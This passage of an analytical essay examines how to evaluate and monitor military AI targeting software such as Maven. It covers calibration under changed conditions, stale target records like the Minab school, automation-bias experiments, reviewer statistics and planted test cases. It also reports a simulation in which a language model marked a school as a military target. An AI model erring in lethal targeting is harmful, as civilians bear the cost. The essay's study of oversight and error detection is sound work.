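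The two studies are compatible, because a method can improve calibration and still leave a large error, and because severe cloud removes information that a new scanner mostly preserves. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it in familiar ones. An army therefore has to decide which conditions matter most to it, and it can't test for changes it hasn't thought of.

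#### Sets of labels and reweighted cases

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, say 90 percent. For each of 99 verified buildings, staff subtract the score that the software gave the correct label from 1. They sort the results and take the 90th smallest. If it is 0.6, a new building gets every label that scores at least 0.4. A building that scores 0.9 for military and 0.1 for civilian gets only "military", while one that scores 0.55 and 0.45 gets both labels, so the officer knows that the software can't settle the question.

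The 90 percent figure holds on average if the 99 buildings that staff verified are, in effect, a random sample from the same group as the new ones. That isn't true in the city, where buildings scored 0.9 still get the single label "military" although about two thirds of them are civilian.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps the old program and trains a second model to estimate when the old program is right. This still needs labelled cases from the new place, but it can take fewer than retraining. For example, if the old program's errors there are random, the second model only has to learn one number, the share of cases the old program gets right.

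Reweighting, which can correct for selective labels, can also adjust for new conditions. It needs no new labels, but it makes a stronger assumption, that the probability of each outcome given the recorded features, P(Y given X), is unchanged. If staff expect nine in ten of the next nominations to come from cities, the earlier accuracies of 95 percent in open country and 70 percent in the city give a predicted accuracy of 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 70 = 72.5 percent. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the general version, which gives more weight to old cases whose recorded features are common in the new data. The method also needs some verified cases of every kind, so it can't predict accuracy in snow if staff have no verified cases from snow.

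#### Confidence written by language models

Maven now also contains large language models alongside its recognition models, and they can look for patterns across thousands of detections, according to CSIS. A language model asked about the warehouse may write that it is "90 percent confident" that the building holds ammunition. The model generates this figure as part of its text, so calibrating the image scores doesn't correct it, and experiments with clouds and scanners can't be used to predict how well calibrated it will be in new conditions.

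Staff can check this score against verified outcomes like any other, but they would have to repeat the check after changing the model or the wording of the question. This matters for Maven because Anthropic's Claude had provided its language functions, and in 2026 the Pentagon took steps to make its suppliers remove Claude, which Anthropic challenged in court. A replacement might be better or worse calibrated, and the old model's record would not show which. Staff could find out sooner by testing both models on the same archived cases with known answers.

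### Estimating accuracy without labels

If nobody can verify cases in the new district, staff can still make a rough estimate of the software's accuracy there from its confidence scores. One method is called average thresholded confidence. Suppose the software was right about 800 of 1,000 verified images, or 80 percent. Staff find the confidence score that 80 percent of those images exceeded, say 0.7. If 55 percent of images in the new district exceed 0.7, they estimate that the software is 55 percent accurate there.

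The method is sensible if the software's confidence falls with its accuracy. In the Air Force test it evidently didn't. If every image had a confidence of 0.9, all of them would have exceeded the threshold, and staff would have estimated 100 percent accuracy for software that was right a quarter of the time.

Another method compares several programs that developers trained in the same way from different random starting points. The share of images on which two of them agree serves as an estimate of their accuracy. This is less arbitrary than it sounds. Suppose that for a certain kind of image, 90 percent of the programs answer "launcher", and 90 percent of those images do show launchers. Two programs picked at random agree if both answer "launcher" or neither does:

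0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A single program is right if it answers "launcher" and there is one, or answers "no launcher" and there isn't. The probability of this is again 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement equals accuracy, so staff could find the accuracy without labels by measuring agreement.

The calculation works because the votes are calibrated. If staff move the same programs to a setting where only 32 percent of such images show launchers, the programs still agree 82 percent of the time, but each is right only 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 36 percent of the time. So the method gives the right answer when the programs are still calibrated after the move, but whether they are still calibrated is what staff wanted to find out.

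#### Two cities with the same pictures

A better method could avoid some of these mistakes, but no method can avoid them all. Suppose two cities produce the same images, phone records and scores. In one, 900 of the 1,000 buildings scored 0.9 are ammunition stores. In the other, 320 are, and the rest are grain and furniture depots that look the same from outside. A method that uses only the inputs and scores must give the same estimate for both cities.

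Suppose an AI targeting system receives the same images in two cities, but its recommendations are correct 90 percent of the time in one and 32 percent in the other. If it reports 90 percent confidence in both, it is calibrated in the first city and overconfident by 58 points in the second. The best compromise is 61 percent, which is off by 29 points in each. More images or a larger model wouldn't help, because the images don't differ between the cities.

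This is why *Entropic Projection Alignment* calls the problem ill-posed when the new conditions can differ in any way from the old ones. Every method that works rules out some of the possible cities beforehand. Reweighting rules out cities where buildings that look the same have a different chance of being military than before, and the base-rate equation rules out cities where civilian buildings look different than before.

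Staff can partly test such assumptions. If only the base rate has changed, the scores in the new city must be a mixture, in some proportion, of the scores that military and civilian buildings received at the front. If no proportion fits, the assumption is wrong. But a good fit doesn't prove it right, as the example of the city with no military buildings and many loading bays showed.

The argument covers every possible shift, and most real shifts are less extreme. Grain depots are unlikely to resemble ammunition stores in every detail by accident, but an enemy may spend money to make them match. Estimates made without labels are therefore more useful for a change of season than for a change in the enemy's tactics. In either case, verifying even a few buildings helps, because it can distinguish the two cities. If staff inspect 20 of the buildings scored 0.9, they should find about 18 ammunition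 stores in one city and about 6 in the other.

### A record that has gone out of date

With a stale database entry, the change is between two times in the same place rather than between the two cities. When a school replaces a barracks, as at Minab, the entry still lists a barracks.

Many monitoring tools compare today's inputs with those from testing and look for differences. Here the input is the old entry, so they will find none. Software that scored the entry 0.95 when it was correct will still score it 0.95 today. Average thresholded confidence will not fall, and several programs reading the same entry will agree. Reweighting will treat the entry as a typical barracks because all its recorded features match one.

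Only information from outside the entry can expose the change. Such information existed for Minab. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the naval compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review.

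Suppose 300 of a database's 10,000 entries are out of date. The comparison flags 240 of those, along with 5 percent of the 9,700 accurate entries, or 485. Reviewers have 725 entries to examine, about a third of which are out of date. If they judge every one correctly, the share of out-of-date entries falls from 3 percent to about 0.6 percent, a large improvement for the work involved. The 60 out-of-date entries that remain are most likely at places that public maps cover badly.

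An enemy could also mark a headquarters as a school on a public map, which is a reason to have a person check each flagged entry, and preferably a new photograph of the site, before anyone deletes the entry.

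## Automation bias and what human review adds

A person who reviews targeting recommendations is a safeguard only if they notice the wrong ones. Automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, can prevent that. The reviewer may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss something because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative.

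During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The organisation's practice of defaulting to the automated settings then helped the error go uncorrected.

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The label may not fit perfectly, since a crew that misread a correct display would make the same mistake as one that distrusted it.

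Errors of omission are harder to notice. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which software highlights one building while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander can reject that building but has little chance to consider the unmarked ones. A missing warning can also mislead people, as when staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Suppose staff working without a tool would spot 60 of 100 outdated entries. If a new tool flags 50 of them and the staff stop checking the rest, they will find at most 50, fewer than they would have found without the tool, even though every alert was correct.

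### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide, and the pictures hid some of the aircraft's features.

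After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answers. The source was either an AI program or a human analyst, and was described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time.

How often participants changed their answers on an AI's advice depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

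The curve includes every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or caused one, so the fall from 25 to 16 percent could reflect stubbornness as easily as good judgement. However, among participants with low practice scores, accuracy in using the program's corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased, which points to good judgement.

Most participants were also close to guessing. They averaged 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, where chance would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow the recommendations of a program described as well tested, so calling that a bias seems harsh.

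Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey who had attended university. For the main comparison, they used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
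| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 9.0 and 18.2 percent both measure how often the public followed wrong advice, but with different denominators. The 9.0 percent is the public's 143 mistakes divided by all 1,592 trials, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. About half of the advice was wrong, so the mistakes came from roughly 796 trials, which gives 18 percent. The cadets made 20 mistakes in roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, or 8 percent. The published 18.2 and 8.3 percent come from a statistical model of the wrong-advice trials alone, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background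 and trust in AI.

The higher pair is the better guide to what happens when software is wrong. Even 8.3 percent somewhat understates the danger, because wrong advice can't mislead a cadet whose first answer was already wrong. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, wrong advice changed about 11 percent of those right answers.

The 45 percent figure for rejecting correct advice needs more caution. If half of the advice was correct, both groups rejected nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The study probably counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer. A cadet who correctly calls an aircraft friendly, gets the same answer from the program and keeps it would then count as averse. The number of trials supports this reading. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and a 4 in 9 chance of AI advice, there should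 be about 1,560 trials with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. There would be far fewer if the study had included only trials in which the program's advice differed from the participant's answer.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from people's confidence in their first answers. They still conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and the figures don't support that conclusion.

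The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public is firmer, but its cause is unclear. West Point's teaching about AI and combat decisions may explain it, but cadets were not randomly assigned to attend. They were also much better at the task. The model adjusts for practice scores, but these come from only five rounds and measure skill roughly. The public sample dates from 2022, when fewer people had knowingly used AI tools. The groups also differed in gender, with men making up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public sample.

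### From ten aircraft to a shift of nominations

The participants in these experiments had learned from feedback how good they were at the task. Officers who approve strikes rarely get feedback, for the same reasons that calibration is hard to check, so they have little basis for adjusting how much they trust the software.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how feedback affects people's reliance on a chatbot. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the chatbot that was always right 67 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21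 percent of the time. Without feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 percent.

Reliance began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The participants were civilians, and the two-option questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got 47 percent right. An analyst who has studied a district for a year would surely be harder to mislead about it, but can't count on seeing the kind of evidence that reduced reliance in the experiment.

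When people get no feedback on whether advice was right, they may instead trust an adviser who tends to agree with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) compares this strategy with learning from known outcomes. But an officer and a program that rely on the same drone video tend to make the same mistakes, and the officer will see each shared mistake as agreement and trust the program more.

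Participants in the trials that Kahn and colleagues analysed could also see the answer, because the wings and tail were visible on the screen. An officer looking at a warehouse roof can't see what is inside. Horowitz and Kahn found that switching rose by three or four percentage points in the harder rounds, when the pictures showed less and people had less time. An officer who can't check the answer will probably rely on the advice more than the cadets did.

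The median cadet finished the whole survey, including the questions about AI, in 12 minutes. The survey therefore didn't test how people respond to advice late in a long shift, or after watching the program get hundreds of cases right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was steadily accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, which gave people much more reason to stay alert than software that is wrong once in fifty cases would.

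The experiments couldn't measure errors of omission, because in rounds without a recommendation participants gave one answer and moved on, with no alert to wait for. A test would have to include some pictures in which the software fails to mark an enemy aircraft, and show them both to people using the software and to people searching without it. That experiment might be more important for a system that searches thousands of buildings and shows an officer forty.

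### Israeli and Australian experiments

*Black Box Warfare*, a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

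Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticizes legal and ethical writers for repeating the claim that people rubber-stamp AI recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

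He has a point. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, makes the kind of claim he objects to when it asserts that realistic conditions "systematically" turn on-the-loop supervision into rubber-stamping, which no experiment has established. But the Israeli comparison is between two sources of information, and people can prefer one source without judging either well. If participants approved 70 percent of strikes proposed by software and 80 percent of those proposed by analysts, and only half of each were justified, they would favor the analysts and still approve far too many of the software's recommendations.

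In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a different kind of aid, labels like those of image recognition software. They had 81 officer cadets control a simulated gun with a mouse. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera. Some clips had labels, which were either right or wrong. The cadets were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

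The labels made no statistically significant difference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the fuller report, limits this finding to fairly straightforward situations where people feel confident in what they see. The researchers had also told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them.

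The study had 81 participants, few enough that it could easily have missed an effect. In one set of clips, the cadets were right about 70 percent of the time, and the estimated effect of correct labels was zero. But the margin of error is wide enough that correct labels could have brought their accuracy as low as 61 percent or as high as 78 percent.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of American officers at two war colleges. They trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. But the officers were responding to descriptions of AI and didn't have to judge any advice from it, so the survey can't show whether they would catch a mistake.

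Together, the military experiments give little support to the idea that soldiers believe whatever a computer tells them. But the participants were fresh and attentive, and they knew that researchers were watching. None of the experiments reproduced the conditions the Israeli officers described for Lavender, where they reviewed names at speed for weeks without learning the results.

### What a reviewer adds to 1,000 recommendations

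Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and 50 of the correct ones. That leaves 920 approved recommendations, of which 850 are correct and 70 are wrong. Precision has risen from 90 percent to 92.4 percent (850/920).

If the reviewer spends two minutes on each recommendation, the work takes about 33 hours, or a little over an hour for each of the 30 wrong strikes prevented. The reviewer also turns away 50 real targets. Review is still worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 1.7 times (50/30) as bad as letting a real target go. Turning away a real target does less harm if the rejection only sends the file back for more intelligence.

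But officers still signed off on 70 of the 100 mistakes. An equally good second reviewer who judges independently would catch about 21 of those. A second reviewer who looks at the same screen and reasons the same way may catch almost none.

An army that doesn't know the outcomes can't see any of this. What it can see is that the reviewer approved 920 of 1,000 recommendations. Very different reviewers could have produced that figure:

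| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Approval rate | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 30 | 50 | 92% | 92.4% |
| Someone who rejects 80 at random | 8 | 72 | 92% | 90.0% |
| Someone with a good independent source | 75 | 5 | 92% | 97.3% |

The approval rate also doesn't depend reliably on the quality of the software. An officer who rejects only buildings close to a hospital might approve 92 percent of recommendations whether 100 of them are wrong or 400. A commander's report that officers accept nearly everything a system proposes is equally consistent with excellent software and with reviewers who have stopped checking, so it is not evidence that the system is accurate. A low approval rate could likewise come from bad software or from reviewers' aversion to the software.

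The calculation also shows what Lyell and Coiera's finding could mean in practice. If better software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers relax and catch one of them, 19 get through instead of 70. The army is much better off, although review now contributes almost nothing. If the war then moves to a new city and the software starts making 200 mistakes in 1,000, reviewers who still catch one in twenty will let 190 through. Review would have weakened while the software was making few mistakes, and the approval rate would have barely changed.

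Besides catching errors, a human commander can decide that a correctly identified, lawful target isn't worth destroying a street for. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and that armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and strike everything. Software that produces fifty lawful targets a day removes that practical limit. If the reviewer considers only whether the recommendation is correct, nobody decides whether the target is worth attacking.

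### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported remedy is practice on cases with known answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people distinguished good advice from bad only when they received feedback. Armies could give officers this feedback by having them review archived nominations whose outcomes investigators have since established, or planted test cases. The experiments covered five conversations, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts. Practice on easy cases could also leave officers too confident about hard ones.

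General training about AI has weaker support. The cadets did better than the public, but in the model of wrong-advice trials, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it's unclear which part of a West Point education would have helped. If the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found reflects cause and effect, the little knowledge people gain from a one-day course could make things worse by moving them from the 20 percent end towards the 25 percent peak.

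Many proposals would have officers record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer. This could plausibly help, because someone who has already written "grain depot" has to notice when the software's answer differs. The aircraft experiments can't show whether it works, since every participant answered first and no comparison group saw the advice from the start. Wrong advice still led participants to change some right answers. I would adopt the practice anyway, because it leaves a record of what officers thought before the software could influence them, which an analyst can compare with the software's output. It would take time, and an officer who expects to see the answer in a moment may not try very hard.

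Showing uncertainty changes behaviour, though perhaps not for the better. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, even though the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. Similarly, an officer who reads "0.9" beside a building can't know how far to trust it unless somebody has checked the calibration of the scores. A blanket warning that the software can err may be no better, because it doesn't help people judge which labels to doubt. The Australian cadets had such a warning, and they seem to have ignored right and wrong labels alike.

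The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the Israeli study, explanations reduced aversion and, according to its abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But greater willingness to approve strikes is an improvement only if the strikes are justified, and an explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they get people to engage critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

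For the warehouse, the explanation "military trucks and suspicious calls" mostly encourages the officer to agree. A link to the original footage, the date of each call and a note that nobody has seen inside would give the officer something to check. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. Armies that add chat functions to targeting platforms should probably worry about this, since the chat may persuade officers without making them better informed.

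None of these military experiments tested a minimum time for each review. The aircraft experiments varied the time limit, but the rounds with less time also had more obscured pictures, so the separate effects of time and obscured pictures are unknown. A two-minute minimum would rule out 20-second approvals, but it wouldn't ensure that officers used the time well. If the evidence that would expose a mistake is in another database, an officer could study the screen for an hour and still approve the same building.

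### When the fault is in the orders

All these remedies try to correct the operator's thinking. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a bad strike results from a decision higher up, not from an individual's automation bias. The Patriot losses partly fit this description, because the crews' reliance on automated settings was established practice. So does the account of Lavender in which the army approved the list and told officers they needn't examine the raw intelligence, since an officer who obeys such an order may fully understand the software's faults.

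cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* makes a broader version of the argument, listing incentives, political resistance to accountability and the systems' opacity alongside automation bias as reasons why human oversight fails. The explanations can overlap. A commander who believes the software is nearly infallible may write an order that makes everyone below act as if it were, and the commander's belief could itself be automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams to test the effect of procedures, which studies of individuals at a screen can't do.

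Some procedures encourage approval without telling officers to trust the system. If approving a nomination takes one minute but rejecting it requires a written justification that takes 15, an officer who wants to reject 19 of 240 nominations needs 285 minutes for the rejections and 221 for the approvals. The total of 506 minutes is 26 more than an eight-hour shift, so the officer will have to stay late, leave nominations unread or approve a few that looked doubtful. Training the officer to be more sceptical would lead to more rejections and an even longer shift. Requiring written reasons for approvals instead would reverse the incentive and force the army to decide how many strikes its staff can properly examine in a day.

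## Monitoring a system in use without outcomes

A unit that relies on targeting software needs some warning when the software goes wrong, even if it will be months before anyone learns what was in the buildings it recommended as targets. Figures collected daily can give staff part of that warning. They can't establish calibration, which requires outcomes, but a sudden change in one of them can show investigators where to look first.

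| Signal | What a change may reveal | What it misses | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Unfamiliar buildings, or a fault after an update | Decoys that replace real launchers one for one | Scores also rise when the enemy moves more ammunition in |
| Input drift | Snow, a new sensor or a dead feed | A new use behind the same walls | Harmless changes trigger alarms when there are many images |
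| Age of records | Entries nobody has confirmed for years | A site that changed last week | A clerical edit makes an old entry look new |
| Disagreement between independent sources | A mistake by at least one of them | Mistakes they share | A worse informant looks like worse software |
| Override rate | A run of nominations that officers doubt | Mistakes officers can't see | Tired officers may reject fewer |
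| Review time | Approvals too quick for a real check | Long study of the wrong evidence | An officer leaves a file open over lunch |

Lenders track the scores of their credit models in a similar way. *Which Loans, Not How Many*, a 2026 paper on monitoring such models, lists stability indices among the usual checks. A common one compares the share of cases in each score band now with the share at testing:

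index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the shares of buildings scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 were 20, 20, 20 and 40 percent in testing, and are now 35, 20, 15 and 30 percent. The population stability index is then 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 should be investigated and a value above 0.25 is serious. But the index measures only the change in shares, so it can't show whether the enemy has moved more ammunition into the district or the software has begun to mistake delivery vans for army trucks.

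Staff should set the alarm for input drift by the size of a change, not its statistical significance. If one sensor's share of 10,000 daily images rises from 50 to 52 percent, the new share is four standard errors from the old one, but the change probably doesn't matter.

The age of a record is more useful for a case like Minab. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, repeats Bloomberg's finding that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, almost seven years before the strike. To catch such cases, staff need the date when someone last observed how a site was being used, rather than the date of the last edit, which may only have corrected a spelling mistake.

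The analyst's remark was also a disagreement between sources, and a single disagreement like that deserves a person's attention. Rates of disagreement are harder to interpret, because a rise can come from either source becoming less accurate. Suppose the software is right about 90 percent of buildings and a network of residents is right about 80 percent, with independent errors. They disagree on 26 percent of buildings. If the software's accuracy falls to 70 percent, disagreement rises to 38 percent, but it would also rise to 38 percent if the residents' accuracy fell to 65 percent and the software's stayed the same.

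A low overall override rate can mean either good software or careless reviewers, so it helps to split the rate by score. If officers reject nominations scored 0.6 no more often than those scored 0.95, either the scores or the reviews are failing to separate good nominations from bad. A higher rejection rate at low scores is only weakly reassuring, because officers can see the scores and may be rejecting nominations just because the number is low.

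Defense One (2026) treats the Minab strike as evidence that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps, but one strike can't establish that. An army that records review times could compare how often random audits find mistakes in quick and slow approvals. Officers probably spend longest on the doubtful cases, though, which would make slow reviews look worse than they are.

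### What the makers of Maven now say it flags

Bloomberg reported that, after the Minab strike, Palantir added features to Maven that check for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target, and that these features had already caught some anomalies.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, also based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. Some are meant to help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. Maven still can't correct an outdated entry in the official databases, so someone has to act on a flag for it to be useful.

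People close to the work made these claims without giving figures. "Some anomalies" could mean 5 out of 6 bad records or 5 out of 500. It is also unknown how many sound records the features flag, which matters because reviewers who get 50 false warnings a day will soon click past them. Staff could find out by feeding Maven a few hundred records whose accuracy they already know.

### Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

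Many airports use the same idea to test human baggage screeners. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without learning whether they would notice one, so software called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes more than 20 years of work on the British programme for cabin bags.

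In the system Hofer and Schwaninger describe, a screener who spots the planted item sees a message confirming it. If the screener doesn't respond within a set time, a message says they missed one. If the screener raises an alarm when the software has planted nothing, a message says so, and the alarm may concern a real threat.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists the four possible outcomes: a screener can flag or pass a bag that contains a threat, and can flag or pass one that doesn't. Airports need to count false alarms as well as detected threats, because a screener who flags every bag will detect every threat.

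QinetiQ, a supplier, claims that planted images increase motivation and vigilance. This is plausible, since people tend to miss very rare things, partly because they get used to answering "nothing there", and planting makes threats less rare. The measured catch rate may therefore be higher than it would be if the planting stopped.

A known weakness is that some planted images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of planted images, and the screeners found artefacts in 24 percent of them. The screeners were looking for flaws, so they might not notice as many in the few seconds they normally spend on a bag. But if they recognised a quarter of the planted images as fakes and caught all of those, while catching only 40 percent of the others, the airport would record a catch rate of 55 percent.

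Small samples are another problem, especially for judging individual screeners, which Hofer and Schwaninger studied. If a screener catches 18 of 20 planted threats, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

### A version for targeting

Airport tests plant dangerous items that the screener should flag, but a targeting test would plant harmless buildings that look like targets and that the officer should reject. Staff could take a grain depot that soldiers have already searched and put it in the review queue with its original drone footage, phone intercepts and a score of 0.9. They would also need to plant some confirmed military buildings, because otherwise an officer who rejects everything would get a perfect result.

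The results would make override rates much more informative. Suppose officers reject 30 percent of planted non-targets, 5.6 percent of planted real targets and 8 percent of ordinary nominations. If e is the share of ordinary nominations that are wrong, then

0.30e + 0.056(1 − e) = 0.08

and e is about 10 percent. The staff have estimated the software's precision, 90 percent, without learning the outcome of any ordinary nomination.

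The estimate depends on the planted cases being as hard to judge as the real ones. If officers catch only 15 percent of the software's real mistakes, the same override rate means about 26 percent of nominations are wrong. The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 planted cases of each kind and 1,000 ordinary nominations, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so a unit would have to pool results from many officers over months.

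The test could lead someone to bomb the grain depot. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir's representatives that parts of its platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. On such a system, an officer who fails the test by approving the depot would start an attack on it.

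Even a very reliable barrier might not be enough. If each officer sees five planted non-targets per shift and approves 30 percent of them, an army with 20 such shifts a day would approve about 11,000 in a year. A barrier that fails once in 10,000 approvals would let roughly one through that year.

The army therefore needs several safeguards that don't depend on one another:

- Weapons accept only orders with an authorisation code that a separate system issues to real nominations. This is safer than marking the planted ones "test", because a lost mark would turn a test into a live order.
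- The record behind the officer's screen contains the coordinates of an empty stretch of sea, and only the display shows the depot's location.
- The system reveals the test as soon as the officer decides, then deletes the case from every target list and from any data used for retraining.
- Staff suspend the tests when the unit is under attack.

Past nominations that an investigation later found to be wrong would make the most realistic tests, since they come with real evidence and somebody has already accepted them. They would probably still be too easy, because they include only mistakes that people discovered. Officers will also recognise famous cases such as Minab, so those cases are unsuitable as tests.

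Staff can give known non-targets to the software as well as to the officers. The company Vals AI did something similar in a simulation with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026), the model marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of trials. That is a serious failure, but repeated trials on one school don't show how many other schools the model would misjudge, and the simulation did not test a fielded system.

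### New versions and old nominations

Before an army replaces its software, it can run the new version on the same live data as the old one and store the results where officers can't see them. Suppose both versions classify 1,000 buildings and disagree about 50. One of them must be right about each of the 50, so investigators need to visit only those to find out which version is more accurate. If the new version is right about 35 and the old one about 15, the new version gets 20 more buildings right per 1,000. The investigators still won't know how often both versions are wrong about the other 950.

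Silent running also can't show how officers would respond to the new version. The old version still influences where drones fly, so there may be little footage of the buildings that the new version rates as most suspicious.

Facts about old nominations sometimes emerge months later, for instance when the army captures a district. Staff should then compare the outcomes with two sets of scores. The original scores show whether officers had good reason to trust the software at the time. New scores, which the current version calculates from the archived data, show whether it would do better today. The new scores are useful only if developers kept those outcomes out of the current version's training, since a program can score well on cases it was trained on.

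### An alarm that updates with each verified case

Suppose outcomes do arrive, but slowly. Six of the first 20 verified nominations with a score of 0.9 are wrong. If the score were right, staff would expect 2 errors and would see 6 or more only about 1 percent of the time.

That calculation is valid if the staff decided beforehand to check the errors once, after 20 cases. If they check after every case, they are more likely to see a bad run by chance. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, and the staff raise an alarm whenever the probability of at least that many errors is 5 percent or less, the chance of a false alarm by the twentieth case is about 9 percent. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such repeated test will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model never changes.

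One solution is a running total called an e-value, which starts at 1. Before seeing any results, staff choose an accuracy that would worry them, say 70 percent. Each correct nomination then multiplies the total by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each error multiplies it by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the software really is right 90 percent of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.9 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.3/0.1) = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

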